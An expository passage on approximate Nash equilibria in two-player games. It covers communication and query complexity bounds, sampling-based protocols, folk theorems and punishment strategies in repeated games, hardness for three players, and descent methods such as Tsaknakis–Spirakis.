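Suppose first that the players cannot communicate. The earliest algorithm with a guarantee of 3/4 does not work here, because it requires each player to know the cell with the other's highest payoff. Goldberg and Pastink reach 3/4 when the players agree in advance only on which row and which column is number 1. The row player finds a best response i to column 1 and plays rows 1 and i with probability 1/2 each. The column player finds a best response j to row 1 and plays columns 1 and j with probability 1/2 each.

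To bound the row player's regret, let k be a best response to what the column player does. Row k earns (Rₖ₁ + Rₖⱼ)/2. The players land on row i and column 1 with probability 1/4, so the row player earns at least Rᵢ₁/4. This is at least Rₖ₁/4, because i is a best response to column 1. The regret is therefore at most

(Rₖ₁ + Rₖⱼ)/2 − Rₖ₁/4 = Rₖ₁/4 + Rₖⱼ/2 ≤ 3/4,

and the same argument covers the column player. The bound is tight. If rows i and k both earn 1 against column 1, only row k earns 1 against column j, and row 1 earns nothing, then the row player gets 1/4 where 1 was available.

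One short message lowers the guarantee to 1/2. In the three-step algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues, the players can agree to start from row 1. The column player then only has to send the number of the best response j to that row, which takes 20 bits if there are a million columns, and needs no message in return.

If only one player may send messages, no protocol can guarantee a constant below 1/2, however long the messages are. Goldberg and Pastink prove this with a game in which the row player picks √n of the n columns and earns 1 if the column player's choice is among them. The column player earns 1 in one favourite column and 0 in all others. The row player may send all of R but receives nothing, so it does not know which column is the favourite.

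With 10,000 columns, the row player picks 100 at a time, so there is some column that it picks at most 1% of the time. Suppose this column is the favourite and the column player plays it with probability p. The column player's regret is then 1 − p. When a selection misses the favourite, the row player could improve the selection by swapping in the favourite for the selected column that the column player plays least. The swap gains p and loses at most (1 − p)/100, so the row player's regret is at least 0.99(p − (1 − p)/100). Whatever p is, one of the two regrets is at least 0.495, and this bound approaches 1/2 as n grows.

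With no messages, the limit is slightly higher, at 0.501. The proof has two cases, depending on how much the players' strategies change with their matrices. If the column player's strategy varies a lot, it can take three forms that hardly overlap. Goldberg and Pastink then build a matrix with three useful rows, each earning at least 0.85 against one form and at most 0.1 against the other two. Because the row player doesn't know which form to expect, they must give one of these rows a probability of at most 1/3, which can leave a regret of 0.517. If neither player's strategy varies that much, each always puts about 5% of the probability on much the same actions. The guessing game can then include extra rows and columns that catch this probability, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to a regret of about 0.499. Goldberg and Pastink left open where the true limit lies between 0.501 and 3/4.

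One-way messages do not help players reach a well-supported equilibrium with error below 1. Suppose only the row player can send messages, and it earns 1 for matching the column player's choice between two columns and 0 otherwise. The column player earns 1 in one of the two columns and 0 in the other, whatever the row player does, and the row player cannot tell which column is the good one. For any error below 1, the column player must always play the good column. Whichever row the row player uses then earns 0 in one of the two cases, while the other row earns 1.

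### Sending a strategy as a short list

If both players can send messages, they can achieve a regret below 1/2. Neither player can write down the difference game alone, so the row player solves (R, −R) and the column player solves (−C, C).

However, each player then holds a strategy that the other needs. The row player computes y*, which the column player should play in the low-value profile, and the column player computes x̂, which the row player should play. Such a strategy can have n different probabilities, so sending it in full would take at least on the order of n bits. In Goldberg and Pastink's protocol, the players instead send a random sample from the strategy, a technique that Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta had used to show that every game has approximate equilibria that use few actions.

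Suppose the row player wants to send x*. They draw

k = ⌈ln n/ε²⌉

rows at random from x*, repeats allowed, and let x_s be the strategy that picks an entry of this list at random. Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to the short lists for well-supported equilibria. Against any one column, x_s earns more than ε less than x* with probability at most e^(−2kε²), which is at most 1/n². The probability that this happens for any of the n columns is therefore at most 1/n. The row player can compute all n payoffs from R and draw a new list in the rare case that one of them is too low. The list that the row player sends secures at least v_r − ε.

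A row's index takes log₂ n bits, so the list takes on the order of log² n/ε² bits. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, the list has 1,382 entries of 20 bits each, or 27,640 bits, while the matrix has a trillion payoffs.

Similarly, the row player can check that every row has payoff at most v_r + ε against a sample of y*. In both cases the guarantee concerns the sender's own payoffs, so the sender can verify it before sending the sample.

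The protocols require the check to cover every column. Goldberg and Pastink compare the sample with x* only against y*. Every row that x* uses earns exactly v_r against y*, so every sample passes this test. Czumaj and colleagues state the lemma for all of the opponent's actions.

A sample can be far from the original strategy and still have nearly the same payoffs. In hide-and-seek with 1,000 places, the hider's best strategy gives each place a probability of 0.1%. With ε = 0.1 the sample has 691 entries, so at least 309 places never appear in it. If a place appears five times, a seeker who looks there finds the hider 0.7% of the time instead of 0.1%.

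### The protocol for 0.382

Czumaj and colleagues turn their threshold test into this protocol:

1. The row player solves (R, −R) and the column player solves (−C, C).
2. They exchange v_r and v_c, rounded to order log n bits.
3. If both values are at most 0.382, the row player sends a sample of y*, and the column player sends a sample of x̂. Each plays the strategy they receive.
4. Otherwise the player with the larger value, say the row player, sends a sample x_s of x*.
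5. The column player finds a best response j to x_s, sends its number and plays it.
6. The row player finds a best response r to j, and plays x_s with probability 1/(2 − v_r) and r with the remaining probability.

If the protocol ends at step 3, the samples raise each cap by at most ε, so both regrets are at most 0.382 + ε. If it continues, x_s earns at least v_r − ε instead of v_r, which raises the row player's regret by at most ε. The column player's bound does not change, because j is an exact best response to x_s. The row player must mix r with x_s and not with the original x*, because column j could be a worse response to x*, and the row player cannot check this without knowing C. Goldberg and Pastink's earlier threshold test gives 0.438 in this setting.

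The protocol relies on honest reports. When the two friends choosing between the concert and the match follow it, both values are 1/3, so they reach the equilibrium in which both randomise and each earns 1/3. If the row player falsely reports a value of 1 and sends "always the concert" as x*, the column player's best response is also the concert, and the row player earns 1. Goldberg and Pastink leave protocols that reward truthful reports to future work.

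### Well-supported equilibria with few bits

For well-supported equilibria, Czumaj and colleagues reach 0.6528 + ε, also with order log² n/ε² bits of communication, which improved on Goldberg and Pastink's 0.732. The players send samples of all four strategies and run the algorithm on the samples. They raise the threshold by ε, as they would for any approximate solution of the zero-sum games.

The remaining steps need few bits because the sample uses only order log n rows. After the column player sends j, the row player sends their payoffs in column j for the rows on the list. The column player can then work out the second column, j′, and the players exchange the payoffs in these two columns for the same rows. In win-lose games, a similar protocol guarantees 1/2 + ε.

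The algorithm that guarantees 1/2 + δ in every game does not adapt as well. Deligkas and colleagues report that it needs order n log n bits. Most of its steps would need only order log² n bits, but the final search for a pair of short strategies seems to need order n. They compare this search to the disjointness problem, in which two people each hold a list and must find out whether the lists share an item. That problem takes order n bits even with randomisation. Another protocol might avoid this obstacle to their algorithm.

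| Bits exchanged | Regret the players can guarantee | Well-supported error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 (below 0.501 is impossible) | nothing below 1 |
| One-way, any number | 1/2 (best possible) | nothing below 1 |
| Both ways, order log² n | 0.382 | 0.6528 |
| Both ways, order n log n | 0.382 | 1/2 |
| One whole matrix, order n² | 0.30954 | 1/2 |

The guarantees from the third row on hold up to an arbitrarily small constant, and the last row shows what a player can then compute in polynomial time.

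### Unknown payoffs and queries

When nobody knows the payoffs at first and an algorithm has to query them one cell at a time, the algorithm is judged by how many queries it makes. It can still use the difference game, since each query reveals both players' payoffs. Fearnley and Savani use that game to reach an approximation of 0.382 with order n log n/ε² queries.

*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) started this work on bimatrix games. Finding an exact equilibrium requires all n² queries, even in a zero-sum game. The three-step algorithm for a regret of 1/2 needs only 2n − 1, for the n cells of the starting row and the n − 1 other cells of column j.

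Fearnley and Savani prove that deterministic algorithms need order n² queries to find an ε-equilibrium when ε is below 1/2. In their proof, an adversary chooses the payoffs as the algorithm queries them. In every cell, one player gets 1 and the other gets 0. The adversary lets the column player win the first εn cells that the algorithm queries in each column, and the row player win any later ones. If the algorithm makes fewer than εn²/2 queries, at least half of the columns have received fewer than εn, and the column player could still win every cell in any one of these. The algorithm's output must give one of them a probability of at most 2/n. The adversary lets the column player win every cell in that column, and the row player win every unqueried cell in the others.

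The column player could now earn 1 by playing the special column. The row player could earn at least 1 − ε − 2/n by choosing a row uniformly at random, since in every other column the column player wins at most a fraction ε of the cells. The players' actual payoffs add up to 1, so their regrets add up to at least 1 − ε − 2/n, and one player's regret is at least half of that. A linear program would solve this game exactly if the payoffs were known, so the only difficulty is learning them.

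Randomisation defeats this adversary when the payoffs are fixed before the algorithm draws cells at random. Order log n/ε² draws then estimate the average payoff of one action well, and order n log n/ε² draws cover all actions. Goldberg and Roth (2013), in *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria*, use random draws to solve zero-sum games approximately. Their algorithm gives more weight to actions that have done well, like the procedure that builds a strategy one column at a time, but it weights both players' actions. In every round, it draws an action for each player in proportion to the weights and queries the payoff of every reply to each drawn action. After 9 ln n/ε² rounds, the frequencies of the drawn actions form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability.

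The saving appears only in very large games. For an error of 0.1 in the zero-sum game, the guarantee requires about 7,200·n·ln n queries, including repeats. This is less than the n² needed to query every cell only if each player has more than about 81,000 actions. In smaller games, the guarantee alone gives no reason to prefer the method to querying every cell.

Czumaj and colleagues use this method to solve (R, −R) and (−C, C) approximately, raise the threshold by ε, and query columns j and j′ in full. They reach 0.6528 + ε for well-supported equilibria with order n log n/ε² queries. Deligkas and colleagues reach 1/2 + 3ε + δ with order n log n/ε⁴ queries. They sample order log n/ε² rows from x*, query every cell in these rows, and run the last two cases of their algorithm on this small part of the game. They conjecture that going below 1/2 for well-supported equilibria takes order n² queries,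 even for randomised algorithms.

Randomisation stops helping when the error must shrink as the game grows. Fearnley and Savani show that any randomised algorithm needs order n² queries to reach a regret of 1/(6n). In their games, the column player always wins in one column, and in every other column the row player wins in a single cell, placed at random. An algorithm has to find that cell to tell the two kinds of column apart, which takes order n queries per column.

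Later work on zero-sum games studies a stronger query, which returns the payoffs of all actions against a chosen pair of mixed strategies. For an m × n game, order √(log m · log n)/ε of these queries are enough to find an ε-approximate equilibrium. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that the number deterministic algorithms need grows with the number of actions.

### Small errors cost almost a whole matrix

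An approximate equilibrium with any constant error ε has a short description, because each player can replace their exact equilibrium strategy with a small sample from it. To check it, each player computes their own regret and reports in one bit whether it is at most ε. These facts make it plausible, but do not prove, that a protocol can find such an equilibrium with few bits for every constant ε.

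Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, showed that for some constant ε > 0, any protocol for finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a general n × n two-player game needs at least n^ε bits of communication, even if it uses randomness. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised this bound to n^(2−o(1)), where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For a small enough constant error, the players can therefore do little better than send a whole matrix. Unlike the results about polynomial time, these bounds hold even for players with unlimited computing power and do not rest on an unproven assumption.

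Both proofs begin with a path in a graph of N vertices. The players must find where a path ends, but each holds only part of the information about every vertex, so they must exchange bits to learn which vertex comes next. In Göös and Rubinstein's version, finding an end takes on the order of N bits, up to logarithmic factors. The proofs then encode the graph as a continuous function whose approximate fixed points, the points it barely moves, all reveal an end of a path.

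The last step turns the function f into a game between Alice and Bob, who each pick a point. Alice earns more the closer her point is to Bob's, and Bob earns more the closer his point is to the value of f at Alice's point. At an approximate equilibrium, both points lie close to a point that f barely moves, so the equilibrium can be used to find an end of a path.

Neither player can compute f alone, so each action also includes a guess about the other player's information, and correct guesses earn higher payoffs. The number of actions grows exponentially with the length of these guesses. Göös and Rubinstein cut the information about each vertex from order log N bits to a constant number, which is one reason their bound comes close to n².

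The two players can also carry out any query algorithm by telling each other their payoffs in each cell it queries, so an algorithm with few queries would give a short protocol. Randomised algorithms therefore need close to n² payoff queries for the same small ε. The earlier bound for constant errors covered only deterministic algorithms.

Neither paper gives a useful value for ε. For errors between this tiny constant and 0.382, these results do not show whether order log² n bits, or some higher power of log n, is enough.

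The bounds also apply to players who learn by playing the same game repeatedly. A learning rule is called uncoupled if each player uses only their own payoffs and the history of play. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm observed that the fastest such rule needs as many rounds as the best protocol needs bits, up to a logarithmic factor, because players can signal through their actions. So for small ε, every uncoupled rule takes close to n² rounds to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in the worst case. The protocol for ε = 0.382 gives a rule that takes only a power of log n rounds, but its players spend those rounds signalling instead of trying to earn a high payoff.

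Correlated equilibria take far less communication to reach. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by departing from the recommendation. In 2018, Göös and Rubinstein cited a protocol that reaches approximate ones with order n log n bits, and it was open whether a power of log n would suffice. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) showed that it does, with a protocol that uses (log n)^O(1/ε) bits for any constant ε.

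## The value as a threat in repeated games

Repeated play lets players exchange information, and it also changes which outcomes are equilibria. Each of the two players can threaten to hold the other's payoff down to the value the other can guarantee. Game theorists used the solutions of the zero-sum games (R, −R) and (−C, C) to construct such threats long before anyone used them to build approximate equilibria.

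Suppose the players repeat (R, C) forever, see each other's actions after every round, and care only about their long-run average payoff. A strategy can then depend on all past actions.

### The folk theorem

A pair of average payoffs (a, b) is feasible if some mixture of the cells in the payoff table yields it. It is individually rational if a ≥ v_r and b ≥ v_c, so that neither player gets less than they could secure alone. The folk theorem states that the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with average payoffs (a, b) exactly when the pair is feasible and individually rational. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) attributes the name to game theorists having known the result long before it appeared in print.

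One direction of the proof is short. Long-run average payoffs are averages of cell payoffs, so they are feasible. A row player who plays x* in every round gets at least v_r on average, however the column player reacts to the history, so no equilibrium can give the row player less than v_r. By the same argument, no equilibrium can give the column player less than v_c.

For the other direction, the players agree on a schedule that plays each cell in proportion to its weight. If the weights are rational, a fixed cycle does this exactly. Otherwise the schedule's frequencies only have to approach the weights. If the row player departs from the schedule, the column player switches to y* for good, and if the column player departs, the row player switches to x̂ for good. A deviation can raise the deviator's payoff in one round, which doesn't change an average over infinitely many rounds. After that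 the deviator earns at most their value, which is no more than the schedule would have given them.

The two punishments x̂ and y* together form the low-value profile. In the repeated game, the players keep this profile as a threat, and any agreed payoff must be at least the value.

### Computing an equilibrium of the repeated game

No polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding an exact equilibrium of a one-shot bimatrix game, but *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives one for the repeated game with average payoffs. In the repeated game, players can follow a schedule that gives the cells any weights, so the products xᵢyⱼ that make the one-shot problem hard do not arise, and a linear program can find a good mixture. For example, the two friends can alternate between the concert and the match and earn 3/4 each, which they cannot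 do by randomising independently.

The algorithm works as follows, with the choice of mixture that Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, use in their extension to games whose state changes during play:

1. Solve (R, −R) and (−C, C) to get v_r, v_c, y* and x̂.
2. Find the mixture of cells that gives the less favoured player the largest advantage t over their value:

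maximise t
subject to Σᵢⱼ λᵢⱼRᵢⱼ ≥ v_r + t, Σᵢⱼ λᵢⱼCᵢⱼ ≥ v_c + t,
where the weights λᵢⱼ are nonnegative and add up to 1.

3. If t is positive, turn the weights into a cycle. Some optimal solution uses at most two cells, so the cycle repeats one outcome a certain number of times and then the other.
4. If a player deviates, the opponent plays y* or x̂ for N rounds, where N is greater than 1/t. The cycle then resumes at the point where it broke off.

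The condition on N comes from comparing a deviation's gain with the loss that follows. A deviation gains the player at most 1 in the round where it happens, but it also inserts N rounds in which the player earns at least t less than the cycle's average. If N is above 1/t, every deviation loses more than it gains, however often the player deviates.

If t is 0, the players have nothing to gain from cooperating, and Munoz de Cote and Littman let each play their maximin strategy, x* and ŷ. This is not always an equilibrium. If the column player's payoffs are all 0, for instance, ŷ can be any column, and x* need not be a best response to it. The fix is to check whether either player can earn more than their value against the other's maximin strategy. If the row player can earn more than v_r against ŷ, then ŷ and the row player's best response to it form an exact one-shot equilibrium. If the column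 player could gain by switching to another column, mixing a little of that column into ŷ would give both players more than their values, which is impossible when t = 0. The same argument holds with the roles reversed. If neither player can earn more than their value, (x*, ŷ) is itself an equilibrium.

### The patrol and the smuggler

In the running game, the values are 1/2 for the patrol and 2/7 for the smuggler. Suppose the patrol always watches route 1, and in every five rounds the smuggler takes route 1 three times and route 2 twice. The payoffs are (1, 0) in 60% of the rounds and (0, 1) in 40%, so the patrol averages 0.6 and the smuggler 0.4, each above that player's value.

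The patrol can gain 1 by watching route 2 in a round when the smuggler goes there. The smuggler then plays y*, taking each route half the time, and the patrol earns 1/2 per round whatever it does. That is 0.1 less than before, so ten rounds of punishment cancel the gain exactly and eleven make the deviation a loss. The smuggler can gain 1 by taking route 2 when route 1 is scheduled. The patrol then plays x̂ = (2/7, 5/7), which lowers the smuggler's payoff by 0.4 − 2/7 ≈ 0.114 per round, so nine rounds are enough. The linear program gives a slightly better mixture, with averages of 17/28 and 11/28. Ten rounds of punishment are then enough for both players, but the cycle is 28 rounds long.

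The length of punishment needed to deter a deviation depends on how the cycle resumes afterwards. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, outline a version in which the cycle restarts from the beginning after each punishment. Suppose the cycle starts with the three rounds that favour the patrol. The patrol can collect 3, gain 1 more by deviating in the fourth round, receive 1/2 in each of eleven punishment rounds, and start again. It never has to play the rest of the cycle, so it earns 9.5 in fifteen rounds, or 0.633 per round. With this rule, it takes seventeen rounds of punishment to deter the patrol.

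The arrangement is far from an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Against a patrol that always watches route 1, the smuggler gets 0.4 but could earn 1, a regret of 0.6. But regret assumes that the opponent's play stays the same after a deviation, and here the patrol would respond. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption lowers the payoffs of players who learn by minimising ordinary regret. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, such players end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action, earn 0.6 each, although their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes a measure of regret that includes the opponent's reactions, and tit-for-tat does well on it.

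### Threats worth carrying out

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that its maker would not want to carry out. This game appeared earlier as a case where the low-value profile does badly:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The row player's value is 1/2 and the column player's is 0. If the row player always plays row 1 and the column player alternates between the columns, their average payoffs are 3/4 and 1/2, respectively. The column player would rather play column 1 every time, and the row player threatens to respond to that by playing row 2 forever. Carrying out this threat would give the row player 0 per round, whereas row 1 guarantees 1/2, so the column player has good reason to doubt the threat.

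A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those with deviations. Punishing for a limited time is enough to meet this requirement when only long-run averages count. Here three rounds of row 2 deter the column player, and the row player's losses in those rounds do not affect the long-run average. Conitzer, in *Repeated games*, describes a simpler procedure that punishes for ever, and notes that the more complicated algorithm of Littman and Stone produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

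Long-run averages make this easy because they give no weight to any finite number of rounds. Players usually care more about the near future, and a discount factor γ below 1 models this by multiplying a payoff's weight by γ for each round of delay. Burkov and Chaib-draa prefer to read γ as the probability that the game continues for another round, since a machine can always fail.

In the running game, a permanent threat is credible even with discounting, because (x̂, y*) is an exact equilibrium of the one-shot game. Once both players have switched to it, neither gains by deviating. How patient the players must be depends on the order of rounds in the cycle. If the patrol catches the smuggler in rounds 1, 3 and 5 of each cycle, the arrangement holds at γ = 0.9 and at every higher discount factor. If the three catches come in a row, it fails at 0.9, because after the third catch the patrol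 would earn nothing for two rounds, so it prefers to deviate. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study robust strategies, which stay optimal after every history at every high enough discount factor. They prove a folk theorem for these strategies when players observe each other's actions, with an adapted punishment level.

In most games the low-value profile is not an equilibrium, so the players need a reason to punish. Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example due to Dilip Abreu, in which two firms choose low, medium or high output and the discount factor γ is 4/7. If firm 1 deviates, it must produce medium output for one round while firm 2 produces high output, for payoffs of −4 and 5. From then on firm 1 produces low output and firm 2 medium, for payoffs of 3 and 15 per round. Firm 1's discounted average is (3/7)(−4) + (4/7)(3) = 0, and it cooperates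 in its own punishment because refusing would only restart it. Firm 2 averages 75/7 ≈ 10.7 by carrying out the punishment. If it produced medium output in the first round instead, it would earn 7 once and then be punished the same way, for an average of 3.

### Three or more players

With three players, two of them punish the third by keeping that player's payoff as low as they can, and they randomise independently. The probability of each combination of their actions is again a product of unknowns, so the punishment level is no longer the value of a two-player zero-sum game. Borgs and colleagues prove that approximating this level to within 3/n² is NP-hard in games with n actions per player, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1. An efficient algorithm for this approximation would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

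The proof starts from the problem of colouring a graph's n vertices with three colours so that neighbours always differ. Players 1 and 2 each name a vertex and a colour. Player 3 earns 1 for correctly guessing the vertex that one of them named. Player 3 also earns 1 if their two answers give one vertex two colours or two neighbours the same colour. If the graph has a valid colouring, players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to an average of 1/n by each naming a uniformly random vertex with its correct colour. If it has none, player 3 can always earn at least 1/n + 1/(3n²) on average. Either player 1 or player 2 favours some vertex, which player 3 can guess, or both spread their choices almost evenly and contradict each other often enough to give player 3 that much.

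An algorithm might still find an equilibrium of the repeated game without computing the punishment level, but Borgs and colleagues show that this is hard too. They take any two-player game and add a third player, the kibitzer, who names one of the two players and an alternative action for that player. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever the switch would have gained, or receives the difference if it would have lost, and the remaining player gets 0. The two players can each guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by best-responding to each other, and the kibitzer can do so by copying player 1's mixed strategy. The payoffs add up to 0, so all three earn exactly 0 at every equilibrium of the repeated game. But the kibitzer could earn more in any round in which the two players were not at an equilibrium of the original game. The two players must therefore play such an equilibrium in every round,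 so solving the three-player repeated game also solves the two-player one-shot game.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is thus PPAD-hard if the allowed error shrinks like a power of 1/n. Some special cases are easier. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Roth, Balcan and colleagues, 2010) gives an efficient approximation for games in which any number of players take turns instead of moving simultaneously.

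### Punishers who share a secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the hardness proof but dispute its relevance to players with limited computing power. If the punishers could share random numbers that the deviator did not know, they would act as a single player, and a linear program would again give the punishment level. In the colouring game, for example, players 1 and 2 could both name the same random vertex and always colour it red. They would never contradict each other, and player 3 would earn 1/n on any graph.

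Halpern and colleagues let the punishers agree on such numbers in full view of the deviator, using only moves in the game:

1. The players follow a fixed cycle until someone deviates.
2. Each punisher creates a public key for encrypting messages and a secret key for decrypting them. They announce the public keys through their moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the others for 1. One punisher then picks a random seed and sends it to the others in encrypted form.
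3. The punishers feed the seed into a pseudorandom function, whose output no polynomial-time observer can tell from true randomness, and use the output to choose their joint action in each round.

An algorithm can find the resulting ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, provided that secure public-key encryption exists and the players are patient enough that the rounds spent on the exchange matter little. The players must also remember their secret keys and be unable to break the encryption. Borgs and colleagues allow deviators unlimited computation, with which a deviator could recover the seed and predict every punishment.

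Halpern and colleagues also give a subgame-perfect version, which limits the length of the punishment as in the two-player case. A further difficulty is that once a public key is known, some program always contains the matching secret key, and switching to that program would be profitable even though nobody could find it quickly. The punishers therefore replace their keys regularly, so that knowing any one secret key helps the deviator little.

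## Checking a result and choosing an algorithm

A guarantee covers the worst game an algorithm could meet, and the regret in a particular game is often much lower. Once an algorithm has produced a pair of strategies (x, y), anyone with the payoffs can compute the actual regret:

1. Compute Ry, the payoff of every row against y, and xᵀC, the payoff of every column against x.
2. Take the largest entry of each. These are the best-response payoffs.
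3. Compute the actual payoffs xᵀRy and xᵀCy.
4. Subtract the actual payoffs from the best-response payoffs.

The smallest ε for which (x, y) is an ε-Nash equilibrium is the larger of the two players' maximum gains from changing strategy alone. This holds whether the strategies came from a linear program, a learning rule or a guess. With 1,000 actions per player, computing both gains takes about two million multiplications. If the algorithm rescaled the payoffs, this calculation should use the original ones.

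For the stricter notion, step 3 uses the payoff of the worst action in the support instead of the average. This makes rounding matter more, because a solver may put a probability of 10⁻¹² on a row that should have none, which hardly changes the regret but can raise the well-supported error to 1. It is best to set such probabilities to zero and rescale the others before checking. Fearnley and colleagues ran all the checks in their experiments in exact arithmetic.

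This game appeared earlier as one in which the low-value and high-value profiles both do badly:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.38, 0.99 | 0.38, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the high-value profile, the row player plays row 1 with probability 0.617 and row 3 with probability 0.383, and the column player plays column 2. Then Ry = (0.38, 0, 1) and xᵀC = (0.994, 0.617). Both players earn 0.617, so the regrets are 0.383 and 0.377.

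### Improving one strategy at a time

Besides keeping the best of the profiles already computed, a cheap improvement is to fix one player's strategy and look for the other player's strategy that makes the larger regret as small as possible. With x fixed, this is a linear program:

minimise h
subject to h ≥ (Ry)ₖ − xᵀRy for every row k,
h ≥ maxⱼ (xᵀC)ⱼ − xᵀCy,
where y is a mixed strategy.

The maximum in the last inequality depends only on x, which is fixed, so it is a constant, and y appears only linearly. The original y is still feasible, so the larger regret cannot increase.

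In the example, keeping the row player's strategy and solving a small linear program for y gives column 1 a probability of 0.808 and lowers the larger regret from 0.383 to 0.072. Fixing the new y and solving a second small linear program for x lowers it to 0.0015. The best mixture of x* and a best response still left a regret of 0.380.

The program is itself a zero-sum game in which the minimising player picks a column j and the maximising player picks either a row k, for a payoff of Rₖⱼ − (xᵀR)ⱼ, or one extra action, for a payoff of maxₗ (xᵀC)ₗ − (xᵀC)ⱼ. Its value is h, and a maximin strategy proves that no y has regret below h against x.

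Alternating between the two players can get stuck, as in this game from *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

At row 1 with column 1, each player earns 0.5 and could earn 1 by switching. If only the column player moves, shifting probability β to column 2, the column player's regret falls to (1 − β)/2 but the row player's rises to (1 + β)/2. The same happens with the roles reversed if only the row player moves. Neither program can therefore bring the larger regret below 1/2, although row 2 with column 2 is an exact equilibrium. If both players shift probability θ, both regrets fall to (1 − θ²)/2.

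### Descent on the larger regret

Tsaknakis and Spirakis (2008), in *An Optimization Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, change both strategies at once. Let f be the larger of the two regrets at (x, y). The method is:

1. Start from any pair of strategies. If one player has the larger regret, change that player's strategy with a linear program until the regrets are equal. This does not raise f.
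2. Look for a pair (x′, y′) to move towards, by solving

minimise γ
subject to γ ≥ (Ry′)ᵢ − xᵀRy′ − x′ᵀRy + xᵀRy for every row i that is a best response to y,
γ ≥ (x′ᵀC)ⱼ − x′ᵀCy − xᵀCy′ + xᵀCy for every column j that is a best response to x,
where x′ and y′ are mixed strategies.

3. If γ is below f by more than a small number δ, move a small part of the way to (x′, y′) and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise stop.

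After a small step of size θ, the larger regret is about f + θ(γ − f). Since γ is the value of a zero-sum game, step 3 is another threshold test, with the current regret f as the threshold.

When the method stops, (x, y) is nearly a stationary point, a point where no small step lowers f to first order. In a game where the two payoffs in every cell add up to the same constant, a stationary point is an exact equilibrium. In other games, its regret can be as high as 1/2. Row 1 with column 1 in the last game is a stationary point, because moving both players lowers the regret by only θ²/2.

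The dual of the program in step 2 supplies better strategies. It gives a row strategy w that is a best response to y, a column strategy z that is a best response to x, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1. At a stationary point, f is at most ρ times the first right-hand side, with w in place of row i, plus 1 − ρ times the second, with z in place of column j, whatever x′ and y′ are. Setting x′ = x and y′ = z makes the second part zero and leaves f ≤ ρλ, where

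λ = wᵀRz − xᵀRz.

Setting x′ = w and y′ = y gives f ≤ (1 − ρ)μ in the same way, where

μ = wᵀCz − wᵀCy.

Together these imply f ≤ λμ/(λ + μ), so λ and μ must both be large if the stationary point has high regret. Because payoffs are nonnegative, playing w and z gives the row player at least λ and the column player at least μ.

Suppose λ is at least μ. The column player plays z, and the row player plays w with probability 1/(1 + λ − μ) and x otherwise. The row player earns at least λ/(1 + λ − μ), while a best response earns at most 1. The column player's regret comes only from w, since z is a best response to x, and it is at most 1 − μ there. Both regrets are therefore at most

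(1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ).

The better of this profile and the stationary point has a regret of at most 0.3393, with the worst case at λ ≈ 0.813 and μ ≈ 0.583. The descent stops slightly early, so the guarantee is 0.3393 + δ. The number of rounds grows like (1/δ) log(1/δ), and each round solves one or two linear programs.

If the two payoffs in every cell add up to at most 1, then λ + μ is also at most 1, and the stationary point itself has a regret of at most 1/4. This covers every win-lose game in which no cell gives both players 1.

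### A game in which descent and the threshold test both fail

*On Tightness* proves that 0.3393 cannot be improved by a sharper analysis of the same algorithm. After rescaling, its example is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.339 | 0, 0.339 |
| Row 2 | 0.339, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.583 |
| Row 3 | 0.339, 0 | 0.813, 1 | 0.813, 0.583 |

Row 1 and column 1 form a stationary point, where each player earns 0 but could earn 0.339 by switching strategies. The dual strategies are row 3 and column 3. Mixing row 3 with row 1 against column 3 leaves both players with a regret of 0.339. Choosing the best weights for both players gives the same regret.

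The threshold test fails on the same game. Column 1 limits the row player to 0.339 and row 1 limits the column player to 0.339, so both values are below 0.382. The low-value profile is row 1 with column 1, where the descent also stops. Row 2 with column 2 is an exact equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of 1. Both the high-value profile with the best weight and the difference game lead to this equilibrium.

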